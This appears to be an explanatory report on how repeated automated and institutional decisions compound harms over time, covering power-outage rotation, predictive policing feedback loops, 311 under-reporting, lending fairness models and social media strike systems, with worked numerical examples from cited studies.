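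Utilities normally rotate outages in an emergency, restoring one neighbourhood as they cut off the next. Rotation roughly accounts for earlier outages, since a neighbourhood that has just been without power becomes the last in line to lose it again. In 2021 ERCOT ordered such large cuts that many utilities had no spare circuits to rotate, and some neighbourhoods stayed without power until the crisis ended. Their burden grew because one decision stayed in force for days, not because a program kept repeating it.

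Silverstein and other experts suggested dividing the grid into smaller circuits, so that a utility could keep a hospital supplied without also sparing thousands of its neighbours. Faster software might also help. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2025), a conference paper, describes an algorithm that can work out fair power cuts within milliseconds. Its tests covered only a three-bus example and the test grid that Kody and colleagues used.

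The order in which crews restore power after a disaster can add to the burden. According to *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026), utilities generally repair the high-voltage backbone first and then go where they can restore a lot of demand quickly, while giving priority to services such as hospitals and water plants. These rules are reasonable but will tend to leave small, remote communities until late in the repairs after every storm.

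### Why a vulnerability index missed the people losing most

One response is to direct money to vulnerable communities before the next emergency. Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2025) tested this on a synthetic model of the Texas grid in *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*. They simulated power shutoffs to prevent wildfires over five days in June 2021, although Texas utilities had not historically used such shutoffs. A program chose which lines to switch off and which to bury, since a buried line can stay on without starting a fire.

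With no money for burying power lines, simulated outages left 1.22% of electricity demand unmet overall and 2.52% among Indigenous residents. The researchers then gave the program $1 billion, enough to bury about 140 miles of line at their assumed $7 million a mile, and set it to minimise total outages. Losses fell to 0.33% overall and 0.97% for Indigenous residents, which halved the gap to 0.64 percentage points. But Indigenous residents' loss rate went from about twice the overall rate to almost three times, because the program spent the money where each dollar prevented the most outages.

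Next, they added rules modelled on Justice40, a Biden administration initiative that aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. They identified these communities using two federal vulnerability indices. For each index, one version of the rule reserved 40% of the budget for the communities, and another reserved 40% of the reduction in outages.

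| Rule, with $1 billion to spend | Demand lost, everyone | Demand lost, Indigenous residents |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total outages | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| Add one of the four index rules | 0.35–0.45% | 0.88–1.41% |
| Minimise the worst-off group's losses | 0.41–0.53% | 0.75–0.79% |

All four index rules increased total outages, and three left Indigenous residents worse off than having no rule. Pollack and colleagues blame what they call the "curse of aggregation". Each index rates a whole census tract, and Indigenous residents made up less than 5% of the population even in the tracts where their share was highest, so their poverty and exposure barely affected the tract averages. The researchers adapted one index to wildfire risk within Texas, but it still missed the regions with the most outages. Cost was another obstacle, since many of the lines serving those regions would have cost over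 $100 million each to bury.

The rule in the bottom row of the table minimises the loss rate of whichever group is losing the largest share of its electricity. The range in that row covers runs with and without the index rules. The rule helped Indigenous residents but somewhat increased outages overall, and the researchers say that whether this trade-off is worthwhile is a political question. The simulation also assumes that everyone at the same point on the grid loses power equally, so it cannot show differences between Indigenous households and their immediate neighbours.

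### When patrols produce the crime data

None of the decisions in these grid examples changed the fire forecasts or demand figures. Predictive policing is different, because sending officers to an area affects how much crime the police record there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied this effect with a version of Pólya's urn, the model that Laufer applied to risk scores.

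Suppose a police officer covers two areas and has an urn containing one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every morning the officer draws a ball, patrols the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Nobody records crime in the other area that day.

If both areas have the same crime rate, patrols should eventually be split evenly, but the long-run split is random, as in Laufer's version. The area with more old records at the start is likely to keep getting more patrols. The result is more extreme if the rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that when an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols.

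However, "eventually" can be a very long time. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, the second area would take almost 4,000 years to get even two-thirds of the visits, by a rough calculation that ignores luck. The theorem establishes where the process ends up, but the speed depends on how many crimes the police record and how soon old records drop out.

The researchers' simulation of Oakland, California, used more realistic numbers. They took estimates of drug use from earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac and compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The busier area had 609 past records and the other had 379. An officer on patrol would find an average of 3.69 incidents a day in the busier area and 2.82 in the other. If patrols were split in proportion to crime, the officer would go to the busier area 56.7% of the time.

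The old records send the officer to the busier area 61.6% of the time. On an average day, the busier area will produce 0.616 × 3.69 = 2.27 new records and the other will produce 0.384 × 2.82 = 1.08. The busier area therefore supplies 68% of the new data, which pushes its share of patrols even further from the correct figure.

To correct for this, the system discards some of the incidents that patrols find. If officers go to an area 61.6% of the time, the system discards each incident they find there with a probability of 61.6%. In the other area, the probability is 38.4%. The remaining records average 0.87 a day in the first area and 0.67 in the second, so the first area has 56.7% of the total, which matches the true split.

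| Days | Patrols to the busier area, uncorrected | Patrols to the busier area, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| 200 | 64.4% | 60.5% |

This run updates the split only every 100 days and never deletes old records. In the Oakland simulation, each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day, so new data replaced old data much faster. Within 1,000 days, the uncorrected version sent nearly every patrol to the busier area, while the corrected one settled near the true split.

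Discarding incidents wastes more than half of them in this example. Ensign and colleagues point out that the system could instead keep them all and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. Both methods need access only to the prediction software's input data, so a police department could use either one without changing the software.

The researchers also tried the correction on PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles police were using at the time. In simulated years, PredPol's predictions swung widely from run to run and did not settle at the true rates. With the correction's filtered data, they were still noisy but centred on the true rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a more recent simulation of Baltimore, also found that in one scenario with 40 officers, patrols were spread less evenly between neighbourhoods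 after 300 days than on the first day. These are all simulations, so they show how the software could behave, not how any police force has used its predictions.

Because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, crimes that residents report weaken the loop, but they don't remove it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the Oakland example, the paper's formula gives the busier area a long-run share of about 60%, still above the correct 56.7%. Even that result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the same rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting rates often differ, and that their correction may then fail.

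### Street problems that go unreported

Lenders see repayment records only for the loans they approve, and city services have a similar gap in their data. Many North American cities learn about fallen trees and potholes from residents who call a number such as 311. If few reports come from a neighbourhood, its streets may be in good condition or its residents may not be reporting the problems, and the number of reports alone cannot show which.

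*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeat reports about the same problem to separate how often problems occur from how often residents report them. The first report proves that the problem exists. The researchers then count how many more arrive before an inspector comes or a set period ends. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 fallen branches, each observed for five days after its first report. If residents send 100 further reports over those 500 branch-days, the reporting rate is 0.2 a day, and a new branch will lie there an average of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 days before anyone reports it. If they sent only 50 further reports, the average would be ten days.

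The method assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate. That is plausible for a fallen tree on a public street but not for bed bugs in an apartment building, where neighbours talk to each other. The researchers checked their estimates against storm damage, because they knew roughly when it had occurred.

They applied the method to reports about street trees in New York City from 2017 to 2020. The first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Damage to roots, sewers or sidewalks, which is harder to notice, took an average of 111 days to be reported in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Reporting was faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger white population, even among trees with similar risk ratings. These patterns remained after accounting for population density.

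Slow reporting can delay service to a neighbourhood in two ways. New York's parks department gives priority to problems that are dangerous, were reported earlier or have been reported more often. A neighbourhood that reports slowly joins the queue late and then sends fewer of the repeat reports that would move it forward. Department staff, rather than an algorithm, make these scheduling decisions, and they could treat every report the same way and still reach some neighbourhoods later.

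The city resolved half of the problems with the highest-risk trees within 2 days of their occurrence in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. Reporting delays account for only part of that difference. In the Bronx, residents reported such trees quickly, but the city was slow to deal with them. Liu and colleagues estimate that if inspections and repairs each took one day in Queens, the Bronx and Staten Island, as they did in Manhattan and Brooklyn, total delays in those three boroughs would be similar to Brooklyn's.

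They suggest that the department rank problems by when they probably occurred instead of when someone first called, assign more crews to neighbourhoods that report slowly, and send inspectors there without waiting for reports. The department was considering all three. Quicker crews alone would not bring the other boroughs level with Manhattan, because residents there take longer, on average, to first report a high-risk tree than it takes in Manhattan for one to be reported and dealt with.

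## How do loan decisions change who qualifies next time?

A borrower's credit score usually rises when they repay a loan and falls when they default. A refused applicant has no new repayments to show, and after enough refusals they may have a thin file, a credit record with too little in it for a lender to judge them by. The next lender then relies on a record shaped by earlier lenders' decisions.

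*Closing the Loop* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies feedback loops by what the decision changes. A loan may change someone's real ability to repay, for example by paying for training, or it may change only their score. Decisions can also affect who applies next time. An approval, unlike a refusal, adds a case to the lender's training data. The loan's terms can matter too, since a higher interest rate makes default more likely. Most of the models below treat ability and score as the same thing, so anyone whose score rises also becomes more likely to repay.

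### One group, two rounds of loans

Suppose 1,000 people apply for identical loans. 200 of them have a score of 700 and a 90% chance of repaying, 400 have a score of 625 and a 70% chance, and 400 have a score of 550 and a 50% chance. Their average score is 610. Repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and being refused a loan leaves it unchanged. The lender earns $500 from a repaid loan and loses $2,000 on a default, so it breaks even on someone with an 80% chance of repaying.

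A lender that wants the most profit now will approve only the 200 people at 700. Of these, 180 repay and rise to 775, and 20 default and fall to 550. The group's average score rises to 620.5, but the number of people at 700 or above falls to 180. In this model, no one new can ever qualify under a fixed cut-off, because people below it get no chance to raise their scores.

The table compares three cut-offs for the first round. In the second round, the lender approves everyone at 700 or above, and people at 775 have a 95% chance of repaying.

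| Lowest score approved in round one | Loans in round one | Profit in round one | Average score afterwards | People at 700 or above in round two | Profit in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 200 | $50,000 | 620.5 | 180 | $67,500 |
| 625 | 600 | −$50,000 | 623.5 | 460 | $137,500 |
| 550 | 1,000 | −$350,000 | 608.5 | 460 | $137,500 |

The lender expects to lose $250 on each borrower with a score of 625, but these borrowers' scores rise by 7.5 points on average, and 280 of the 400 qualify next time. Lending to people with scores of 550 lowers their scores by 37.5 points on average, enough to leave the whole group slightly worse off than before. After the second round, 171 people still qualify if the lender began with a cut-off of 700, and 423 if it began with 625.

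### How a fairness rule can lower the scores of the group it protects

This example is a small version of the model in Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, which most later work on lending builds on. They define the change in a group's average score as

Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the probability that the lender approves someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in an approved person's score. A group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative.

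If the lender always approves the applicants with the highest scores first, the change in a group's average score (Δμ) rises with the approval rate up to a point and then falls. In the invented group, it peaks at +13.5 points when the lender approves 60% of applicants. Above 68%, the group gains less than the 10.5 points it would have gained from a lender interested only in profit. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. Above 96%, the average score falls, which they call active harm.

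Suppose the lender also serves a group ten times as large, in which 80% of people score 700 and the rest score 550. Turning away good borrowers in the large group would cost the lender more than making bad loans in the small one, so under demographic parity it approves 80% of each. The small group gets four times as many loans as it would without the rule, but its average score rises by only 6 points instead of 10.5. If 97% of the large group scored 700, the same rule would make the small group's average fall.

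Equal opportunity can cause harm in the same way, and it can also reduce lending to the group it is meant to help. Suppose a lender approves 30 of 100 people in the disadvantaged group, including 27 of the 30 who would repay, and 60 of 100 in the other group, including 56 of the 70 who would repay. The disadvantaged group has a lower approval rate overall, but its members who would repay are more likely to be approved (90% versus 80%). Equal opportunity requires those two percentages to match, so the lender may approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues found cases where demographic parity harms a group and equal opportunity helps it, and cases where the opposite happens.

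They also proved that a lender maximising profit never causes active harm. This result assumes that any loan with an expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. The assumption holds in the example, where the lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even and scores rise on average when that chance is above 67%. But if a high interest rate let the lender earn $1,500 from each repaid loan, it would break even at 57% and could profit from loans that lowered borrowers' scores on average.

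The paper's alternative is to target the outcome directly. The lender decides how much profit it will give up, then chooses the loans that raise the disadvantaged group's average score the most. With $100,000 to give up, the lender in the example would approve everyone at 625 or above and no one below. This avoids over-lending, but only if the lender can predict how a loan will affect someone's score.

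### Fair every year, unequal over two years

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) ran the lending model for many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static*. A lender that enforced equal opportunity gave more loans to the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising lender did, but it also produced a wider gap in credit scores. Whether the group was better off therefore depends on how much access to credit matters relative to a good score.

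The simulations also showed that equal opportunity in every round does not guarantee equal opportunity overall. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) attributes this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears in the total. Suppose a lender approves 50% of good payers from both groups in a cautious first year and 90% in a generous second year. Group X has 100 good payers in the first year and 300 in the second, while group Y has 300 and then 100. An audit of either year alone would find no disparity, but over the two years the lender approves 320 of 400 good payers in X (80%) and only 240 of 400 in Y (60%).

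### When lending more also pays the lender

Fairness rules usually cost a lender money on the day it adopts them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when this cost disappears once borrowers return with new scores. They gave a simulated lender a fairness weight, λ, between 0 and 1. The lender picks the cut-offs that minimise

(1 − λ) × (lender's loss) + λ × (unfairness).

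Each policy was then tested on the population it had produced. If a higher weight leaves the lender or the disadvantaged group better off and neither worse off, the lower weight was a poor choice.

In the earlier example, an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying is at the break-even point, where the lender expects to make nothing. Suppose repaying would raise their chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, making that loan worth $250 to the lender. Approving them now is then worth an expected $200 in the next round, because there is an 80% chance that they repay, and if they default, the lender can refuse them next time at no further cost. Lending to applicants just below the break-even point loses a little money now, but the expected later gain is larger.

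The researchers applied this to 2003 US credit scores for white and Black borrowers, using 500,000 simulated applicants. The starting scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers assumed how scores changed after each decision. They assumed that a default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. They defined fairness as lowering the refusal rate of the group that was refused more often, which in this data was Black applicants.

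| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that were worse for everyone | Cut-off for Black applicants at the lowest weight that avoided this |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants did not change in any of these cases. When fairness instead meant closing the gap in refusal rates, the lender did best by ignoring fairness. The lender could also close that gap by refusing more white applicants, but white borrowers were 88% of the population, and losing their business outweighed the gain from lending to more Black borrowers.

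This comparison leaves out the cost of the first round. In the invented group, a cut-off of 625 loses $100,000 more than a cut-off of 700 in round one, then brings in $70,000 more in round two. The lender using 625 is therefore still $30,000 behind after two rounds, although a third round like the second would put it ahead. A lender that is short of cash, or that expects its borrowers to take their next loan from a competitor, might reasonably decide against the lower cut-off.

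Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's measured results can improve because its borrowers are doing worse. In one simulation, repaying a loan did not change a borrower's score, and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. They judged the lender by accuracy, which counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. As the lender approved more Black applicants, many defaulted and became less likely to repay in future. Refusing them later was then more often correct, so measured accuracy rose. When the researchers counted only profits and losses on actual loans, this apparent gain disappeared.

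### Does patience make fairness cheap?

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies the same trade-off over many rounds. It measures fairness by the gap between two groups' average scores after lending, and defines the "price of fairness" as the largest share of profit a lender can lose by keeping this gap below a limit. In a single round, the price can approach 100% even when the two groups start with almost identical scores.

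Over many rounds, they recommend lending both to people who are profitable today and to "investment candidates", who lose the lender money today but whose scores rise on average. The people at 625 in the earlier example are investment candidates. Since the scores of people who get loans tend to rise, both groups eventually collect near the maximum score. The lender loses money at first and then has a large supply of reliable borrowers.

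The proofs need much stronger conditions than this description suggests. In one version, the lender keeps lending only to people who have repaid every time, and the theorem guarantees that the gap will shrink but not that it will close. The theorem also requires a very low probability of default. For example, if one group's advantage is 10 points on a 100-point scale and a constant in the condition is set at 10, nobody who gets a loan can have more than a 1% chance of defaulting. Lending to an investment candidate with that little risk would lose money only if a default cost over 99 times what a repaid loan earns. In the invented group, a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, and the investment candidates default 30% of the time.

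In the other version, the lender can make the gap as small as it likes at no long-run cost, but each person must take many loans before their score changes. If a score could rise by two points or fall by one, the formula would require about 70 loans per person between updates over 100 rounds. Both versions exclude people whose scores would be expected to fall, so any disadvantage among them remains.

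Jabbari and Wang's simulation is more encouraging than their theorems. Over 100 rounds with a million synthetic borrowers, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than the three alternatives they tried, even though the repayment rates did not meet one of the proof's conditions. They used real credit scores only for the single-round tests.

### Who keeps applying?

The models so far assume that everyone comes back for another loan. In *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), the number of applications depends on earlier outcomes. The simulation has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth drawn from US income data in which men are better off. A group applies more often as its average wealth rises, and each approval encourages further applications for a short time. Borrowers become wealthier when they repay a loan.

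Palit and colleagues trained lending software to take these reactions into account and gave it different goals. The table shows the average of ten runs.

| Lender's goal | Profit, in millions | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit and equal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

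The lender met the equal-opportunity goal early on and then behaved almost as if profit were its only goal. Creditworthy men and women had similar chances of approval whenever they applied, but men applied four times as often. The share of women who got a loan in a given period peaked at around 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men kept rising. An audit of approval rates would not have shown this, because it covers only people who apply.

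Closing the wealth gap cost the lender about a third of its profit. The researchers call that loss modest, but few lenders would accept it voluntarily.

The paper's other results make it doubtful that refusals discouraged women from applying. Software that did not anticipate the population's reactions approved nearly everyone in most tests, yet men's wealth still grew about ten times as fast as women's. With so few refusals, the gap must have come mostly from men's head start, since the simulation makes wealthier groups apply more. Real applicants may well give up after a refusal, but this simulation cannot show how many do.

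### The assumptions that decide the result

Whether generous lending helps or harms a group depends heavily on what each model assumes about defaults and refusals.

| Model | Effect of a default | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Score falls | None |
| *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, main simulations | Score falls by 150 | Score falls by 50 |
| Jabbari and Wang | Score falls | None |
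| Palit and colleagues | No change in wealth | No change in wealth, fewer later applications |

In the invented group, a refusal had no effect on a person's score, and lending to everyone was the worst of the three policies for the average score. If each refusal lowered a score by 50 points, lending to everyone would become the least harmful policy: the average would fall by only 1.5 points, compared with 6.5 with a cut-off of 625 and 29.5 with a cut-off of 700. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application can lower a real credit score, but only slightly compared with a default. A 50-point penalty makes more sense as a stand-in for the wider harm of going without credit. In *Simulating Eutopia*, a default does the borrower no harm, so the simulation cannot show harm from lending too much.

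*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (Williams and Kolter, 2019) models loan refusals as harming the whole group. In each round, the share of the group refused loans pulls the group's average chance of repayment towards a fixed level that represents life without credit. A lender that maximises profit separately in each group can make the groups' averages diverge, while a broad class of equal-treatment rules, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, eventually makes them converge.

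The two models also differ on what happens when a lender misjudges borrowers. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a lender that underestimates a group lends it too little, which strengthens the case for a fairness rule. In Williams and Kolter's model, if the lender misjudges the two groups by different amounts, even a fairness rule will almost never close the gap between them.

The models also make assumptions about motivation, since approval may help people become better qualified or reduce their incentive to improve. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) found that "the same fairness constraint can have opposite impact" depending on which effect is stronger, according to VentureBeat's *researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*. All of these models have a single lender, although a real applicant can often try another.

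### The repayments nobody sees

To find out which of these assumptions is right, a lender would need to know what happens to the people it refuses. But it has repayment records only for loans it approved, a problem researchers call selective labels.

Equal opportunity is especially easy to mismeasure because a lender can confirm repayment only for people it approved. The measure compares approval rates across groups among people who would repay. Among people already approved, that rate is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) tested four existing algorithms in a simulated lending market. Three of them had to check their fairness using repayment data from approved applicants only. The four algorithms produced true gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points.

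A lender could fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in those predictions affect the group with more refusals more. Suppose people in groups X and Y are equally likely to repay, and the lender refuses 20% of X and 60% of Y. If it underestimates the repayment rate of refused applicants by 10 points in both groups, its estimate will be 2 points too low for X as a whole and 6 points too low for Y. Y will then appear 4 points less likely to repay than X, even though the groups' true repayment rates are equal.

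The researchers propose approving some people whom a stricter lender would refuse, and giving those cases extra weight. If a lender approves one in ten applicants with a certain score, each approved applicant can stand in for nine refused ones. In the simulation, this reduced the true gap to 3 points, compared with 5 for an algorithm with data on every outcome. The lender also earned about 60% less than it would have with an algorithm designed only to maximize profit.

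The method assumes that everyone the lender might refuse had some chance of approval in an earlier round. Its guarantee fails if the lender never approves anyone with a certain kind of record. In the simulation, though, a version that always refused the least promising applicants still kept the gap to 5 points. The extra loans that let the lender measure its fairness also put people in debt. If defaults are as costly as some of the models assume, some of these borrowers will end up worse off.

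### Evidence from real credit records

None of the four 2026 papers followed real borrowers after a loan or a refusal. Some started from real credit scores, but all four simulated what happened next. Studies of actual credit records support only parts of the loop.

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) that US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups. They attribute this mainly to sparse credit histories rather than to scoring models that fit those groups badly. A better algorithm would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved, because the records lack the necessary information.

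An imprecise score can cause unequal refusals even if it is right on average. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half have a 55% chance. One group has full credit records, so a lender that requires an 80% chance can identify and approve the reliable half. The other group has such thin files that the lender estimates a 75% chance for everyone and refuses them all. The reliable people in that group then can't build the repayment records that would distinguish them from the others.

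Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals. This estimate comes from an economic model of the mortgage market, so it is less certain than their finding that the scores are imprecise. Their results are consistent with refusals keeping credit files thin, but do not prove it, since people also have thin files because they are young, have recently immigrated or have avoided borrowing.

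In the United States, a bankruptcy stays on a credit report for seven or ten years, depending on its type. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) used this difference to measure what happens when the bankruptcy is removed from the report and nothing else changes. Credit scores rose sharply and people borrowed more, but their employment and earnings did not change. This is good evidence that a mark on a record affects later access to credit. It also shows that a higher score need not mean a higher income, which is one reason to doubt that score and ability to repay always rise together.

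That doubt affects the case for investing in borrowers. In the invented group, people scoring 625 had a 70% chance of repaying, and those who repaid rose to a score of 700 and a 90% chance. Suppose instead that half of them always had a 90% chance, the other half always had a 50% chance, and loans made no difference. People with the 90% chance would make up 64% of those who repaid, so the average chance among those who repaid would be about 76%. That is above 70% but below the 80% the lender needs, so a lender that understood this would refuse them again.

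## How do moderation errors accumulate against particular users?

When a social media platform removes a post for breaking its rules, it may record a strike against the author, and each strike makes later penalties heavier. A mistaken strike counts as much as a deserved one until it expires or the author gets it overturned, so someone can lose their account over a few errors that were each minor. The weighted penalty that Kody and colleagues tested on a power grid had the opposite effect, because it used a tally of past outages to steer new ones elsewhere.

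### How strikes work

YouTube usually gives only a warning for a first violation, then a strike that lasts 90 days for a further one. Strikes on Facebook and Instagram last a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*. For most violations, Meta gives no strike if the post is more than 90 days old, and it may count several posts removed together as a single strike. YouTube and Meta can also close an account after one very serious violation.

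Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the Facebook penalties in this table.

| Strikes | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning | No uploads or posts for one week |
| 2 | Limits on some features, such as posting in groups | No uploads or posts for two weeks |
| 3 | Same limits as for two strikes | Possible permanent removal of the channel |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day | – |
| 8 | No posting or commenting for 3 days | – |
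| 9 | No posting or commenting for 7 days | – |
| 10 or more | No posting or commenting for 30 days | – |

Facebook users who keep breaking the rules face increasing penalties before they eventually lose their accounts. Instagram also counts strikes, but it has fewer penalties short of a ban. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, first looked at account bans in a June 2026 case. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board's decision, explains that Instagram's only intermediate penalty is a temporary block on live broadcasts, a feature open only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. Someone who never broadcasts could go from a penalty they don't notice to a permanent ban. The Board also found that Meta's own pages were inconsistent about whether a 30-day block can start at five strikes or at ten.

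On both YouTube's and Meta's platforms, a successful appeal restores the post and removes the strike. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Community Guidelines strike or video removal*, users have six months to appeal and can appeal each strike only once. Creators who delete the video keep the strike and can no longer appeal it. Meta also lets users clear a first strike by completing a short lesson on the rule, and its *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* reports that users have removed millions of strikes this way. Users who received a strike by mistake can use this option too, but they have to complete a lesson on a rule they didn't break.

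Appeals may work less well than these rules suggest. More than 750 people and groups sent the Oversight Board usable comments on its case, and many were users who said they never got an explanation or could not appeal. People with a grievance are the most likely to write in, so we can't tell from the comments how common these problems are.

### Twice the errors, four times the suspensions

Suppose a platform gives users a strike for each post it removes and suspends anyone who gets three. Each user in two groups writes 100 posts, all within the rules, but the filter wrongly removes 1% of the first group's posts and 2% of the second's. If errors are independent, nobody appeals and strikes never expire, the platform will suspend about 8% of the first group and 32% of the second. The second group's suspension rate is about four times as high, even though the filter makes only twice as many errors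 on its posts.

Users average one false strike in the first group and two in the second, so reaching three takes two more than average in the first group but only one more in the second. When errors are rare, doubling the error rate multiplies the chance of reaching a limit of k strikes by almost 2^k, or eight for a limit of three. Here the chance is only four times as high because three errors in 100 posts is not especially rare at these rates.

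The limit itself makes a large difference.

| Strikes before suspension | Suspended at a 1% error rate | Suspended at a 2% error rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 87% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 7.9% | 32% | 4.1 |
| 7 | 0.007% | 0.41% | 57 |

With a limit of seven, about 70 of every million users in the first group would be wrongly suspended, and about 4,100 of every million in the second. Both groups fare far better than with a limit of three, even though the ratio between their wrongful suspension rates is 14 times as large. Someone comparing the two limits by that ratio alone would therefore choose the limit of three, which is worse for both groups.

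Facebook made a change of this kind in 2023. Its old system quickly imposed long penalties such as 30-day blocks, while the new one typically starts restricting accounts at the seventh violation. In *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*, Bickert (2023), then Meta's vice president of content policy, wrote that Meta made the change partly because of its own mistakes. Bickert also reported that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again in the next 60 days, and contrasted them with people "determined to post violating content". But if a filter keeps misreading someone's permitted posts as violations, that person's record will look just like a determined offender's.

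Expiry dates on strikes help people who post less often. If strikes expire after 90 days and someone writes 25 posts in that time instead of 100, their chance of getting three false strikes falls to 0.2% at the lower error rate and 1.3% at the higher one. The risk is greatest for people who post every day, such as journalists, activists and small traders, who may also have the most to lose.

Appeals can create the same fourfold gap even when the filter treats both groups equally. Suppose the filter wrongly removes 2% of everyone's permitted posts. Users in the first group appeal half of these removals and always win, while users in the second never appeal, perhaps because the form is not in their language. After appeals, 1% of the first group's permitted posts and 2% of the second's remain removed, and the platform again suspends 8% of the first group and 32% of the second. An auditor who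 compared only the original removals would find no disparity.

### What automated filters get wrong

Many websites buy their filters from technology companies. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw. The researchers sent them more than five million queries in 2024, drawing on four collections of text that people had already labelled as hateful or not.

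On a collection of short, explicit posts, the services wrongly flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless ones. On a collection of subtler texts, many of them machine-written, Jigsaw's service flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Google's service flagged 39% of the harmless texts and missed 36% of the hateful ones. In one test, Google's service received 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, and labelled 385 as toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

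These figures don't measure how often a filter would flag an ordinary post, because many of the harmless texts concern the same groups as the hateful ones, which makes them unusually hard to classify. The labels are also open to dispute. When two of the researchers reread a sample of supposed false positives, they judged 2% to 13% of them hateful, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 9% to 17%.

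Better evidence of bias comes from a test that doesn't depend on those labels. Hartmann and colleagues changed only the word for a group in each sentence, for example from a majority group to a minority. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmless sentences with words such as "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term. But terms for Latino people often scored lower than terms for white people, so the bias did not affect every minority. The services also tended to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate speech.

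The audit tested individual texts rather than accounts, so it did not measure how errors build up against a user. But if certain words set off a filter, the people who use those words most will repeatedly face the same error, like the people whose surnames the database always split. If a filter wrongly removes 1% of all permitted posts and every error falls on the same tenth of users, more than 99% of that tenth will have at least three false strikes after 100 posts each.

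### Who loses posts, and for what

For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked people about posts and accounts they had lost. They analysed 909 survey responses statistically and studied 207 of them in more detail. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than others.

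The three groups lost different kinds of posts. Conservatives more often reported removals for offensive content, hate speech or misinformation, including misinformation about Covid. Transgender people often reported losing posts that were labelled "adult" but followed the site's rules, or posts about being transgender. Black people often reported losing posts about racism or racial justice. Haimson and colleagues concluded that the conservatives' removed posts often broke the rules, while the other two groups more often lost posts that were permitted or fell into a grey area.

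A count of removals doesn't distinguish correct removals from mistakes. Suppose two people each lose ten posts in a year. The first broke the rules in all ten, while the second broke them in one and had nine removed by mistake. They have the same number of strikes and face the same penalties, but only the second person bears a cumulative burden of wrongful decisions.

The survey relied on people in all three groups to report what they had posted and why it disappeared, and their accounts may be wrong or self-serving. The researchers also wrote that they took "a social justice perspective" and put the concerns of oppressed people first, and a sceptical reader may suspect that this affected how they sorted the grey areas. An earlier study they cite gives some support to their distinction. It found that YouTube moderated comments on right-leaning videos more heavily because of higher levels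 of misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship. To settle the matter, people who don't know who wrote the removed posts would need to judge the posts themselves.

### False strikes in May 2021

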